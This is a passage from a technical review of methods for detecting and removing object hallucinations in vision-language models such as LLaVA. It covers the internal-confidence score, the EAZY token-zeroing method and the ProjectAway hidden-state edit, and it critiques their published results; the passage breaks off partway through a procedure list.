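Results on newer models were mixed. On COCO, the AUROC of internal confidence rose from 0.691 on Qwen3-VL-8B to 0.742 on Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 0.771 on InternVL2-8B to 0.628 on InternVL3.5-8B. Token position scored higher on both newer models, with 0.783 on Qwen3.5 and 0.763 on InternVL3.5. Internal confidence was the least accurate of the seven detectors on InternVL3.5. It doesn't depend on the caption, but that doesn't help much if a model's image patches don't decode into the right words.

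### Combining the detectors

If detectors make different mistakes, combining them should work better than using any one alone. Chen and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple method that learns a weight for each score, on captions of 5,000 COCO training images. They started with token position, added the detectors in groups, and tested each combination on the validation images. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, average precision rose as follows:

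| Scores used | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Token position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + ContextualLens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + internal confidence | 0.66 |
| + output probability and entropy | 0.71 |

AUROC rose from 0.83 with position alone to 0.89 with all the scores.

Internal confidence added 0.05 on top of position and the other four internal detectors, so it must contain some information that they lack. SVAR and PAS added only 0.02, even though both had a much higher AUROC than internal confidence on this model. A detector that looks weak alone can therefore add more to a combination than a stronger one that mostly repeats what position shows.

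Internal confidence also improved the combination for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but made little difference for the other four models in the main test or for Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5. The method needs labelled captions, and weights learned from ordinary descriptions may work badly if a new prompt changes the order of the objects.

HaloProbe, the detector that Zohrabi and colleagues built, deals with position more explicitly. One model, g, estimates the probability that an object is real from its position and from how often the caption mentions it. A second model, f, uses internal signals and learns from data balanced so that position and repetition can't predict the answer. The combined probability that the object is real is

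p = f · g / (f · g + (1 − f)(1 − g))

Suppose the internal signals give f = 0.3, which suggests a hallucination. For an early word with g = 0.9, combining f and g gives 0.79, so the object is still probably real. For a late word with g = 0.6, the result is 0.39. HaloProbe takes its internal signals from attention and output confidence, but internal confidence could be added. If a new prompt changed where hallucinations occur, one could in principle keep f and re-estimate only g.

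## Small, occluded and look-alike objects, and other causes of error

Internal confidence can score a real object too low or an absent object too high. These errors have different causes, and some remedies for one make the other worse.

No published test appears to break down the accuracy of internal confidence by object size or visibility, although COCO's object outlines would make a breakdown by size fairly easy. The experiments on size and occlusion tested models' answers, not this score, so the discussion of small and occluded objects below is mostly reasoning from how the score works.

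### Small objects

Many COCO photographs are 640 pixels wide. LLaVA-1.5 receives them at a width of 336 pixels, so an object 32 pixels wide shrinks to about 17 pixels, little more than one 14-pixel patch.

A square object of this size, equally likely to be anywhere in the image, covers a whole patch in only about 4% of positions and lies across exactly four patches in 64%. It fills about 70% of the patch it covers most, on average, and only 36% in the worst position. A square object half as wide never fills more than 36% of a patch.

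When a small object fills only part of a patch, a high probability for another object in the patch leaves less for the small one, because the probabilities in each reading add up to 1. If a patch that shows mostly plate and a little fork decodes to "plate" with a probability of 0.92, "fork" can't exceed 0.08 there, which is below LLaVA's threshold of 0.1. The fork could still get a higher value at another layer or patch, but a small object covers few patches.

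A large object covers more patches, so it has more chances to reach a high maximum. Suppose each patch of an object has a 24% chance of giving a high reading for the object's name, which is about the rate at which patches decoded to the right word in Neo and colleagues' study. If patches were independent, an object on one patch would get a high reading 24% of the time, an object on four patches 67% of the time, and an object on 33 patches almost always. Real patches aren't independent, and the 24% comes from large objects, so small ones probably do worse.

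Models' answers also get worse as objects shrink. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) reports an intervention study showing that an object's size causally affects whether models perceive it. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measured size in image tokens. They asked 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, to find every instance of a target. The width at which a model found half the targets ranged from under 0.3 to 1.28 tokens. The 32-pixel object is 1.2 tokens wide in LLaVA-1.5, which was not among the 12 models and is much older than most of them.

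The number of tokens matters separately from the number of pixels. Gemini 3.8 lets the user choose how many tokens represent an image. With the pixels unchanged, its recall of 8-pixel targets rose from 0.44 at the lowest setting to 0.71 at the highest.

However, internal confidence may miss a small object that lies across several patches, even when the model recognises it. *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models are good at recognising small objects that are divided into more image tokens. Splitting an object horizontally could make it harder to recognise, though, because vertically adjacent patches are far apart in the sequence (24 positions in LLaVA). When a model writes a caption, it can combine evidence from several patches, whereas internal confidence uses only the highest single reading. The detector could therefore flag a small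 object as a hallucination even though the model named it correctly.

Cropping might help with small objects, though nobody seems to have tested it with internal confidence. Shi and colleagues point out that a crop from the original image can restore detail lost in shrinking, while enlarging the shrunken image cannot. If a 320-pixel crop fills LLaVA's 336-pixel input, a 32-pixel object becomes 2.4 patches wide. The crops need to overlap by at least one object's width, since a two-by-two split without overlap cut through 9 to 19% of the targets in Shi and colleagues' data.

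Small objects don't always score low. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the clock on a church tower scored 98.04%. Their patch-by-patch results provide little evidence about small objects in general, because few of the patches showed one. Of the 55,988 patches, only 11 showed a traffic light and three a baseball bat.

### Occluded objects

Occlusion can leave only small, separate pieces of a large object visible. A chair that measures 100 by 100 pixels in the original photograph covers the area of about 14 patches in LLaVA's input. If a table hides three quarters of the chair, the visible part has the area of three or four patches, and it may be split into pieces, such as a leg and a corner of the backrest, none of which fills a patch.

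These fragments may also not look much like a chair, so a patch could decode to "wood" or "leg" instead. Context can help, because CLIP's attention lets each patch draw on all the others before the image reaches the language model. But attention can also mix in information from the object in front, so a patch showing part of the chair may decode to "table".

Occlusion may partly explain the results for dining tables in the patch test. The correct category was among the top three for only 25.4% of dining table patches but among the top ten for 74.9%. Plates and food cover much of a typical dining table, so their names may often rank above "dining table".

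*Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,365 images that tests how well models understand occlusion. The benchmark uses questions and answers, so it doesn't show how occlusion affects the probabilities at image tokens.

### Word choice

A large, fully visible object can also score low if its patches decode to a different correct word. Jiang and colleagues give results for each COCO category, and the differences are large:

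| Category | Patches tested | Correct category in top three | Correct category in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toilet | 1,131 | 92.0% | 99.6% |
| Stop sign | 237 | 85.7% | 89.9% |
| Cat | 2,239 | 57.7% | 66.5% |
| Cup | 181 | 9.4% | 30.4% |
| Sports ball | 45 | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| Person | 11,528 | 0.5% | 12.6% |

"Person" accounts for about a fifth of all patches. Without it, the share of patches with the correct category in the top three would rise from 32.7% to about 41%.

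"Person" probably scores low because image patches of people decode to more specific words, such as "man" or "woman", whereas a banana or a toothbrush usually has just one common name. The published scores fit this explanation. "Person" never scored above 2.10% in the examples, while in two LLaVA captions "man" scored 96.33% and "woman" 83.76%. The comparison is only suggestive, because some of the low scores may be for people who really were absent from the image.

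The way the detector processes the caption could make this worse. LLaVA wrote "two people" about the church, but the published score is for "person". A patch showing a group might decode to "people" more readily than to "person". If so, scoring the word the model wrote would work better.

One remedy could be to add up the probabilities of several names for the same thing at each reading, such as "man", "woman", "girl" and "player" for a person. Another could be to set a separate threshold for each word. If "person" rarely exceeds 2% even when people are present, a threshold of 10% flags nearly every mention of it, while a lower threshold might still separate real people from invented ones. The first remedy requires a list of synonyms and the second requires labelled images, neither of which the original method needs to compute its score.

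### Names with several tokens and unusual objects

As with "hot dog", part of a name can raise the score of an absent object. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* notes that LLaVA's tokenizer splits "microwave" into "mic", "row" and "ave". Under the original scoring rule, a patch that decodes to "row" because it shows a row of parked cars could give an absent microwave a high score.

The first-token rule avoids this, but it gives the same score to any two names that begin with the same token, such as the COCO categories "baseball bat" and "baseball glove". Similarly, a man in a suit might raise the score of a suitcase that isn't there, since "suitcase" seems to begin with the token "suit".

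Averaging over an object's tokens would reduce the effect of a single misleading token. Jiang and colleagues did this when they used the score to outline objects, but took the maximum for detection. But averaging can also lower the scores of real objects. If a patch decodes to "suit" with a probability of 0.9, at most 0.1 is left for the other tokens of "suitcase" in the same reading.

Most of the evidence for internal confidence's accuracy comes from COCO's 80 categories, although the formula can be applied to other objects. One of the InstructBLIP captions mentions a dishwasher, which isn't a COCO category, so the test excludes it. The tokenizer is likely to split the names of less common objects into more pieces. If it splits "dishwasher" into "dish" and "washer", any plate in the kitchen could raise the dishwasher's score. Such names may partly explain the lower accuracy on Objects365,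 but so could differences in the images and labels.

A threshold that works for objects may not work for other kinds of words either. Jiang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05 with InstructBLIP for a few examples with wrong colours and numbers, compared with 0.2 for objects.

### Look-alike regions

Absent objects often have something in the picture that resembles them. Che, Liu and colleagues, who introduced EAZY in *Hallucinatory Image Tokens*, looked at which image tokens LLaVA attended to when it named an absent object:

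- For a television, it was mainly a microwave with a glass panel and a white frame.
- For a laptop, it was a square black notebook on a desk.
- For a baseball glove, it was the baseball.
- For apples, it was papayas and kiwis.

A look-alike object can mislead internal confidence when an image token covering it encodes the wrong object. If a microwave's patches decode to "microwave", a hallucinated television can still score low.

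LLaVA seems to have mistaken part of a papaya for apples and oranges in a picture of a fruit stand. Its caption listed bananas, apples and oranges, but the picture showed no apples or oranges. Che and colleagues zeroed the 14 image tokens that received the most attention from the two invented fruits. The new caption mentioned neither fruit and correctly named the kiwis. Zeroing only three of those tokens, in the lower part of the papaya, had the same effect. With the logit lens, these three tokens decoded to "apple" and "orange". Internal confidence would probably have accepted both fruits, because the model's image representation contained the same mistake as its caption.

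This may not be the usual pattern, since the regions that led to hallucinated objects in Wang and colleagues' examples usually decoded to other words. Che and colleagues also acknowledge that the logit lens can't find all the image tokens responsible for hallucinations.

### EAZY and the zeroing test

Che and colleagues tested whether the fruit-stand result holds more widely. They first measured how much of a word's attention to the image fell inside the object's bounding box in 500 COCO images, to find the layer where attention best shows which part of the image a word refers to. This share was above 55% in layers 10 to 25 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and highest at layer 15, so they used that layer's attention.

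They then built Hall-COCO, a set of 200 COCO images that reliably cause LLaVA to hallucinate. They used GPT-4o to look for hallucinations in LLaVA's captions, and human annotators identified the objects. The set has 333 real and 284 hallucinated objects.

Zeroing the five image tokens with the most attention for each hallucinated object, then generating the caption again, removed about 74% of the hallucinated objects. The share of images with any hallucination fell from 100% to 32%. With eight tokens zeroed per object, about 80% of hallucinated objects disappeared, compared with only about 10% of real ones.

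EAZY uses this difference to detect hallucinations. Because the hallucinated objects aren't known in advance, it zeroes the top five tokens of every named object at once and flags the objects missing from the new caption.

To correct the caption, EAZY then restores the tokens of the objects it did not flag, keeps those of the flagged objects at zero, and writes a final caption. On average, about nine tokens stay at zero, which is the basis for the claim that about 1.5% of image tokens drive hallucinations.

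That claim is too strong in general. On 500 ordinary COCO images, EAZY reduced LLaVA's CHAIR_I from 14.4% to 11.4% and its CHAIR_S from 49.6% to 38.8%. These reductions are useful, but the share of hallucinated objects fell by only about a fifth. The effect was much larger on Hall-COCO, whose images were chosen because they cause hallucinations.

Like Wang and colleagues' masking test, the zeroing test lacks a control with random positions. Che and colleagues compared zeros with other replacement values, but only at the same high-attention positions. One of these values, the average image token, removed 67% of the hallucinated objects.

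A similar problem affects their estimate that visual errors cause 80% of hallucinations. They added heavy noise to the images, found that 20% of the hallucinated objects stayed in the captions, and attributed the other 80% to visual bias. But the noise also shortened the captions and introduced many new hallucinations, so an object could disappear for reasons unrelated to any visual error.

For detection, Che and colleagues compared EAZY with internal confidence on Hall-COCO. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

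| Measure | Internal confidence | EAZY |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62.6% | 78.8% |
| Real objects accepted | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| Flagged objects that were hallucinated | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| AUROC | 0.722 | 0.784 |
| Average precision, real objects as positives | 0.782 | 0.855 |

The two detectors accepted similar shares of real objects, so it is easy to compare how many hallucinations they caught. Judging by the figures, internal confidence caught about 40% of them and EAZY about 73%.

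EAZY was more accurate than internal confidence on both LLaVA-NeXT (71.9% against 64.3%) and Shikra (69.0% against 56.0%). But these comparisons are harder to interpret, because the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the detectors were tested on different proportions of real and hallucinated objects. On LLaVA-NeXT, about 80% of the objects were real in the test of internal confidence and about 61% in the test of EAZY. Precision depends on this proportion, so EAZY's reported lead of 47 percentage points in the precision of its flags is not a fair comparison.

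Hall-COCO's images were chosen to cause hallucinations, which may also favour EAZY. This could help explain why EAZY did worse than internal confidence when Lai and colleagues tested both on ordinary COCO images.

EAZY can mistake small real objects for hallucinations. Zeroing five image tokens can erase an object that covers only four patches, and in one published failure this removed a real ball from the caption. In another, EAZY removed a real microwave at the edge of the picture, having zeroed more of the image because the word "microwave" has three tokens. Internal confidence may also be low for such objects, so agreement between the two detectors is weaker evidence of a hallucination when the object is small.

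### How the maximum inflates scores

An absent object can also score high by chance. Suppose each reading has a small probability p of being misleadingly high for a given word. If the readings were independent, the probability that at least one of N readings is misleading would be

1 − (1 − p)^N

For LLaVA-1.5, N is 18,432. If p is 1 in 100,000, the detector would miss about 17% of hallucinated objects for this reason alone. It would miss 84% if p is 1 in 10,000, and 1.8% if p is 1 in a million.

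The readings are far from independent. Each layer only adds to the previous hidden state, and neighbouring patches often show the same thing, so misleading readings tend to come in groups. If all 32 readings at a patch moved together, there would be only 576 independent chances, and a rate p of 1 in 100,000 would give about a 0.6% chance of at least one misleading reading. The true figure for a given p should be between that and the figure for fully independent readings, but nobody seems to have measured p.

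Models with more image tokens have more chances for such an error. LLaVA-NeXT can use 2,880 image tokens, which gives 92,160 readings over 32 layers. If the readings were independent and p were again 1 in 100,000, the probability of at least one misleading reading would be 60%. This might help explain why Jiang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.1 for LLaVA-1.5. It can't be the whole explanation, because InstructBLIP has far fewer readings than LLaVA-1.5 but a higher threshold, 0.2. Cropping an image to help with small objects also creates more chances for error, since each crop adds 18,432 readings.

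Using fewer layers would reduce the risk. Jiang, Chen and colleagues found that LLaVA's image tokens tend to decode to punctuation or conjunctions in the last five layers, and the early layers rarely give words that fit the patches. Keeping only the eight layers in between leaves 4,608 readings and lowers the risk from 17% to about 4.5%. But the layers would then have to be chosen for each model, which the original score avoids.

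A detector could also average the highest readings from several patches, so that a single misleading patch counts for less, but it would then miss some small objects that are really in the image. If a clock covers four patches and the detector averages over 32, at least 28 of them show something else and lower the clock's score.

### Objects that the question suggests

Mentioning an object in the question when it isn't in the picture might raise the object's score. A small experiment from July 2026 tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 39 photographs from 13 categories. None showed a lamp, but when asked whether there was one, the model answered "yes" all 39 times.

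The experiment read the image tokens with the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic. The lens estimates which words become more likely in the model's current or later output when a hidden state changes slightly, averaging the effect over many inputs. It then ranks the 32,000 words in the vocabulary, with 1 as the strongest.

| Object | Median rank |
|---|---|
| Present in the image | 16 |
| Absent, but named in the question | 111 |
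| Absent and not named | 430 |

The ordinary logit lens showed the same pattern, with a median rank of about 11 for present objects and ranks in the hundreds or thousands for absent ones. The image tokens therefore distinguished real objects from the suggested lamp even though the model's answer did not. When asked to choose between a lamp and the object that was there, the model answered correctly 77 times out of 78, so it could use this information when the question required it.

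The change from 430 to 111 suggests that naming an object in the question makes its word easier to read at the image tokens. The image tokens could attend to the word "lamp" because the question came before the image. In LLaVA's usual order, the image comes first, so the causal mask prevents its tokens from attending to the question.

Even with the question first, the effect may be too small to cause a detection error. A word ranked 111th has a probability of at most 1/111, or 0.9%, because the 110 words above it are at least as probable. That is well below LLaVA's threshold of 10%. But these are median ranks, while internal confidence is the highest of all the readings, so a suggested object could still pass the threshold if its word ranked much higher at a single patch.

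## Removing an object by projecting out its direction

Detecting an invented object, such as a fork, doesn't remove it from the caption. Jiang and colleagues therefore added ProjectAway, an edit that changes the image tokens so that the model leaves the object out when it describes the picture again. The edit subtracts a vector for the object's word from every image token that points partly in the same direction. Like internal confidence, it needs access to the model's hidden states but no training.

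### The algorithm

ProjectAway has five steps:

1. Pass the object's word through the language model as text and save the hidden state of its last token at a chosen layer. This vector is the text direction, t.
2. Run the image through the model up to the layer chosen for the edit.
3. At that layer, compute the dot product of t with the hidden state k of each image token.
4. If the dot product is positive, replace k with k − α · (k·t / |t|²) · t. Otherwise leave k unchanged.
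5. Let the remaining layers process the edited tokens, and generate the caption again.

For "hot dog", the last token is "dog". Its hidden state already includes information from "hot", so it can represent the whole name. The text direction doesn't depend on the picture, so one could compute it once per name and store it.

The edit subtracts k's component along t, (k·t / |t|²) t, multiplied by the weight α. For example, if t = (2, 0) and k = (3, 4), then k·t is 6 and |t|² is 4, so the component is 1.5t, or (3, 0).

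| Weight α | Vector subtracted | Edited token | Component along t, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 0 |
| 1.5 | (4.5, 0) | (−1.5, 4) | −0.5 |
| 3.5 | (10.5, 0) | (−7.5, 4) | −2.5 |

Only a weight of 1 makes the edited token orthogonal to t. Jiang and colleagues describe ProjectAway as orthogonalising the image tokens, but they used weights of 1.5 for InstructBLIP, 3.5 for LLaVA, and 2 for LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1, all of which reverse the token's component along t. A weight of 3.5 also increases the length of the example token from 5 to 8.5. Tokens less aligned with t grow much less, by about 10% at a cosine similarity of 0.2.

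The reversal matters for what the token contributes to the word. If one ignores the later layers and the normalisation before the output, the edit changes the logit of a word with unembedding row w by

−α · (k·t / |t|²) · (w·t)

At a weight of 1, the component along t stops contributing to "fork". Above 1, it counts against "fork" and any other word whose row points partly along t, which may include "spoon" and "knife".

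Jiang and colleagues remove several objects by applying the edit for one object after another. The order can affect the result when the text directions are similar. For example, the directions could be (1, 0) for "fork" and (0.6, 0.8) for "knife", with the same token (3, 4) and a weight of 3.5. Editing out the fork first gives (−7.5, 4), which has a negative dot product with "knife", so the knife edit skips this token. Editing out the knife first gives (−7.5, −10), which the fork edit skips for the same reason.

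### Removing hallucinations known from annotations

Jiang and colleagues first tested ProjectAway on hallucinations that CHAIR had identified from COCO's annotations, so the detector's errors could not affect the results. InstructBLIP and LLaVA each described 5,000 COCO training images. The researchers edited out each COCO object named in a caption, one at a time, and checked whether the new caption still named it. They then edited out all of an image's hallucinated objects at once and, in another run, all of its correctly detected ones. The counts and CHAIR_S below are for these runs.

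| Objects edited out | Model | Removed singly | Removed all at once | Hallucinated objects in captions | Correctly detected objects in captions | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | InstructBLIP | – | – | 4,545 | 14,178 | 54.1% |
| None | LLaVA | – | – | 4,372 | 15,053 | 51.1% |
| Hallucinated | InstructBLIP | 83.3% | 74.3% | 2,672 | 14,189 | 33.2% |
| Hallucinated | LLaVA | 86.0% | 72.8% | 3,348 | 15,061 | 35.5% |
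| Correctly detected | InstructBLIP | 16.2% | 15.0% | 5,078 | 13,864 | 58.3% |
| Correctly detected | LLaVA | 6.9% | 8.3% | 4,583 | 14,826 | 52.4% |

The edit removed hallucinated objects about five times as often as correctly detected ones in InstructBLIP, and about twelve times as often in LLaVA. (The paper's introduction says that ProjectAway erases both kinds at high rates, but its own results support this only for hallucinated objects.)

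Removing all of an image's hallucinations at once had a lower success rate than removing them one at a time, by 9 percentage points for InstructBLIP and 13 for LLaVA. Jiang and colleagues call the rates similar and conclude that the edits don't interfere with each other. Given the drop, the edits may interfere somewhat, although it could also be that images with many hallucinations are harder to correct.

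The total number of hallucinations fell much less than the removal rates suggest, by 41% for InstructBLIP and 23% for LLaVA. The likely reason is that the new captions contained new hallucinations. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many, but the published figures allow an estimate:

| | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated objects before the edit | 4,545 | 4,372 |
| Removed, at the rate for all at once | about 3,380 | about 3,180 |
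| Left over | about 1,170 | about 1,190 |
| Hallucinated objects after the edit | 2,672 | 3,348 |
| New hallucinations implied | about 1,500 | about 2,160 |

By this estimate, LLaVA added roughly two new hallucinations for every three that the edit removed, and InstructBLIP added a little under one for every two. The estimate assumes that the removal rate counts every object equally. If Jiang and colleagues averaged it over images instead, the numbers would change, but probably not enough to close the gap between 73% and 23%.

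New objects appear in the published examples of edited captions. One caption of four young men at a picnic table mentions chairs and a car, and the edited version mentions neither but adds several backpacks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may replace removed hallucinations with objects it is more confident about. If so, few of the replacements seem to be real, since the number of correctly detected objects rose by only 11 for InstructBLIP and 8 for LLaVA. These are net changes, however, so the edits could have added many real objects while removing nearly as many.

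The runs that edited out correctly detected objects suggest a lot of such turnover. In InstructBLIP, a removal rate of 15.0% means that about 2,130 real objects disappeared, but the total number of real objects fell by only 314, so about 1,800 others must have entered the captions.

### Choosing the layers and the weight

Jiang and colleagues chose the settings on 500 COCO training images whose captions contained at least one hallucination. For LLaVA, they tried all 1,089 combinations of 33 positions for the edit and 33 for the text direction. Each set of 33 consists of the 32 layers and the input to the first layer. They rejected any combination that reduced the number of correctly detected objects.

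For LLaVA, editing layer 19 with a text direction from layer 21 worked best, cutting hallucinations by 25.7%. Many other combinations in the middle layers also worked. For InstructBLIP, editing layer 1 with a text direction from layer 2 worked best, cutting hallucinations by 38.5%. Picking the best of many combinations can exaggerate an effect, but the reductions on 5,000 images were similar, at 23% for LLaVA and 41% for InstructBLIP.

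LLaVA's best edit layer fits other findings about the model. In the case study by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, image patches started to decode into fitting words at layer 19, so a word's text direction is unlikely to match the patches much earlier. An edit far beyond that layer may come too late. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) swapped in hidden states from altered pictures at different depths to find where a model's answer was most sensitive to the swap. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the most sensitive position moved from the image tokens to the answer position at about 58% of the network's depth, near layer 19 of 32. Their test used short answers about unusual pictures, so the depth could differ somewhat for captions.

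In InstructBLIP, the same shift came at 55% of the depth, long after an edit at layer 1. This may be why ProjectAway removed more real objects from InstructBLIP's captions than from LLaVA's, despite the lower weight. When LLaVA generates a caption word, the layers up to the edit still use unedited image tokens, while InstructBLIP has almost no such layers.

Most combinations were unusable for InstructBLIP because they reduced the number of correctly detected objects. Jiang and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. They suggest that LLaVA's fine-tuning brought its image tokens closer to the text representations, so subtracting a word's direction mainly affects that word. InstructBLIP's frozen language model had no such tuning.

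Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained the projector of a LLaVA-style model so that its image tokens matched features the language model already used for text, which improved object removal by 35% over methods based on visual features alone. They used a different kind of edit and didn't compare LLaVA with InstructBLIP, so the result shows only that closer alignment can help.

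The number of image tokens could also matter. InstructBLIP represents the whole picture with a few dozen tokens, so each token probably carries information about several objects, and an edit aimed at one object may damage the others. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The rejection rule was also strict. A net loss of one real object was enough to reject a combination, out of roughly 1,500 in the 500 captions (about three per image). Random variation alone would rule out many harmless combinations. But many combinations passed the same rule for LLaVA, so the rule can't explain the difference between the models.

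With the layers fixed, Jiang and colleagues varied the weight. Higher weights removed more hallucinations, but at very high weights the captions became nonsensical and named no COCO objects, real or hallucinated. These captions would still score perfectly if only removal were measured. Zohrabi and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to pushing hidden states outside the range the model learned during training. They report repetition and unnatural sentences from other edits to a model's internal signals.

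To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues used only weights that didn't reduce the number of correctly detected objects. This rule protects the 80 COCO categories but doesn't check the rest of the caption. A stricter test is to count how many of the original content words survive. *Concepts Are Distributions* (Bhattacharjee, 2026) did this for edits that removed real objects from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions. With a text direction modelled on ProjectAway's, 41% of the other content words survived at a strength of 20 but only 5% at 40, so an edit that is too strong can remove nearly all of the caption's other content. These strengths aren't directly comparable with ProjectAway's weights, because Bhattacharjee edited only the tokens covering the object, before they reached the language model.

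### Weak presence or suppression

The same edit removes most hallucinated objects but few real ones. Jiang and colleagues think this is because hallucinated objects are only weakly present in the image tokens, so they are easier to erase. Their evidence is the difference in removal rates and the lower internal confidence of hallucinated objects.

The geometry doesn't quite support this. At a weight of 1, the edit reduces any positive component along t to zero, whether it starts at 3 or 0.2, so a strong component is no harder to erase than a weak one. At a weight of 3.5, a component of 3 becomes −7.5 and one of 0.2 becomes −0.5. If only this component mattered, real objects should be at least as easy to remove as hallucinated ones.

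The model must therefore have evidence of real objects that the edit doesn't remove. Their patches may also encode them in directions other than t, or under other names, and LLaVA's caption positions can gather evidence before layer 19. Neo and colleagues removed real objects from 72% of LLaVA's descriptions by completely replacing the tokens around them, whereas ProjectAway removed 6.9%. The images and the edits differed, but the gap suggests that most of a real object's representation remains after the subtraction. "Weakly present" could still be right if it means that the model has little of this other evidence for hallucinated objects.

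ProjectAway may instead work by suppressing the word. Once the weight exceeds 1, many image tokens have a component that counts against "fork". This may be enough to stop the model from writing "fork" when it has little reason to, but not when it has strong visual evidence of a fork. Suppression would therefore also remove hallucinated objects more often than real ones, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from the removal rates.

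The effect of the weight gives some support to suppression. If erasing a weak trace were enough, a weight of 1 should achieve most of the removal, but removal kept rising with the weight, and the chosen weights were all above 1. However, the text direction may only roughly match the object's direction in the image tokens. A weight of 1 would then leave part of the trace in place, and a higher weight would remove more of it.

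Suppression also fits better with hallucinations that come mainly from the text. Chen and colleagues found that models still predicted some hallucinated objects when a grey image replaced the picture. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) sorted caption tokens by how much they depend on the image, and found most hallucinated objects among the tokens that hardly depend on it. Most real objects were also in that group, so weak dependence on the image doesn't distinguish hallucinated objects from real ones. If the image tokens contain no trace of a hallucinated fork, there is nothing to erase, but adding a component that points away from "fork" could still keep the word out of the caption.

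The edit may create such a component even when there is no trace of the object to reverse. It changes only tokens with a positive dot product with t, but a token can have one for reasons unrelated to the object. *When Language Overwrites Vision* reports that LLaVA-style image tokens share a general text component, which a word's hidden state may well contain too.

Suppose the first coordinate is the shared component and the second stands for "fork". Let t = (3, 1), and take an image token (5, 0), which has no "fork" component. The dot product is 15 and |t|² is 10, so at a weight of 1 the edit subtracts 1.5 copies of t. The result is (0.5, −1.5), which points away from "fork". At a weight of 3.5, the result is (−10.75, −5.25). A successful removal therefore doesn't prove that the object was in the image tokens.

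The overlap can't be as large as in this example, because a weight of 3.5 would then wreck the shared component, and LLaVA still wrote normal captions. Removing too much of what the tokens have in common damages the rest of the caption. When Bhattacharjee projected out the average direction of the image tokens, the object disappeared from 86.0% of captions, but only 14.1% of the other content words remained.

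Adding the direction instead of subtracting it also suggests that a text direction captures only part of an object. When Bhattacharjee added the text direction of an absent object to the tokens covering another object, LLaVA named the absent object in 32.0% of 150 images. This rose to 59.3% when Bhattacharjee instead replaced those tokens with varied vectors drawn from a distribution fitted to real examples of the absent object. Bhattacharjee concludes that disrupting an object's representation is enough to remove the object, while inserting an object requires tokens that the model can interpret as that object.

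Jiang and colleagues could test their explanation with the data they already have. If objects are easy to remove because they are weakly present, hallucinated objects with very low internal confidence should disappear more often than those with higher confidence. Real objects with similarly low confidence should disappear about as often as hallucinated ones. The paper reports removal rates only for each group as a whole.

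### Edits in unrelated directions

A third possibility is that the direction hardly matters. Any sizeable change to the image tokens changes the caption, and hallucinated objects may be more likely than real ones to disappear when that happens. They tend to come late in captions, so more of the earlier wording can change and affect whether they are mentioned.

To test this, one could subtract vectors of the same length in an unrelated direction from the same image tokens, and count how often each hallucinated object disappears. Jiang and colleagues don't report such a control. The lengths must match because a random direction in LLaVA's 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with any given hidden state, so projecting it out in the usual way would change almost nothing.

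The runs on correctly detected objects are a partial control, because they also changed the image tokens and produced new captions. Hallucinations rose in these runs, from 4,545 to 5,078 for InstructBLIP and from 4,372 to 4,583 for LLaVA. So generating a new caption after an edit doesn't by itself lower the total, and the reductions of 41% and 23% must depend on which directions the edit subtracts.

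But the totals don't show how many of the original hallucinations remained. If an unrelated edit removed half of LLaVA's 4,372 hallucinated objects and the new captions added 2,397 others, the total would be 4,583, the same as observed. Much of the 86.0% removal rate would then come from instability.

Bhattacharjee ran the missing control on real objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 150 images whose captions named the object. Projecting out a direction learned from the object's image region removed the object from 39.3% of captions, while projecting out a random direction of matched size removed it from 0.7%. The choice of direction therefore clearly matters for real objects. The result may not hold for hallucinated objects, which probably have less visual support to keep them in the caption.

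There is also a control for a different edit that does target hallucinations. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, edited InternVL3.5-14B's hidden states as it generated text in ten languages. They compared their chosen direction with random ones of equal size:

| Direction of the edit | Relative change in the share of hallucinated objects |
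|---|---|
| Chosen direction | −13.8% |
| Random, resampled for every token and layer | −2.7% |
| Random, the same for all tokens | +4.7% |

This makes it less likely that just any small disturbance reduces hallucinations. However, their edits were at most about 1% of the hidden state's length, and ProjectAway's may be much larger. The size of an edit can change its effect. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found that random vectors as large as the intended edit had no visible effect on GPT-2-XL's text, but random vectors ten times as large did.

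Work on text-only models shows why the random-projection control is needed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) removed information about a property from a model's hidden states to see whether the model needed it. With one established removal method, random projections harmed the model's performance more than the targeted removal did in two of three cases. Without this control, one could have concluded that the model relied on the removed property, when the damage was mostly general. Two methods that remove information more precisely didn't have this problem.

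For ProjectAway, the text direction of an unrelated word, such as "giraffe" for an image of a kitchen, would be a better control than a random vector. It contains whatever all text directions have in common, and it may disturb the model more. In the GPT-2-XL experiments, a vector made from random text disrupted the output, while a vector of purely random numbers of the same size did not.

If subtracting "giraffe" removed most invented forks, instability would explain much of ProjectAway's success. If it removed hardly any, the edit would depend on the fork's own direction, and comparing weights of 1 and 3.5 on the same objects would show how much the reversal adds. Comparing real and hallucinated objects from the same part of the caption would also control for position, since late words may be easier to remove whether or not they are hallucinated.

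## Detecting and editing together, and rival corrections

The removal tests so far used COCO's annotations to decide which objects to edit out. A user has no such labels, so Jiang and colleagues combined ProjectAway with internal confidence:

1. The model describes the image.
2. The program finds the object words in the caption and computes the internal confidence of each.
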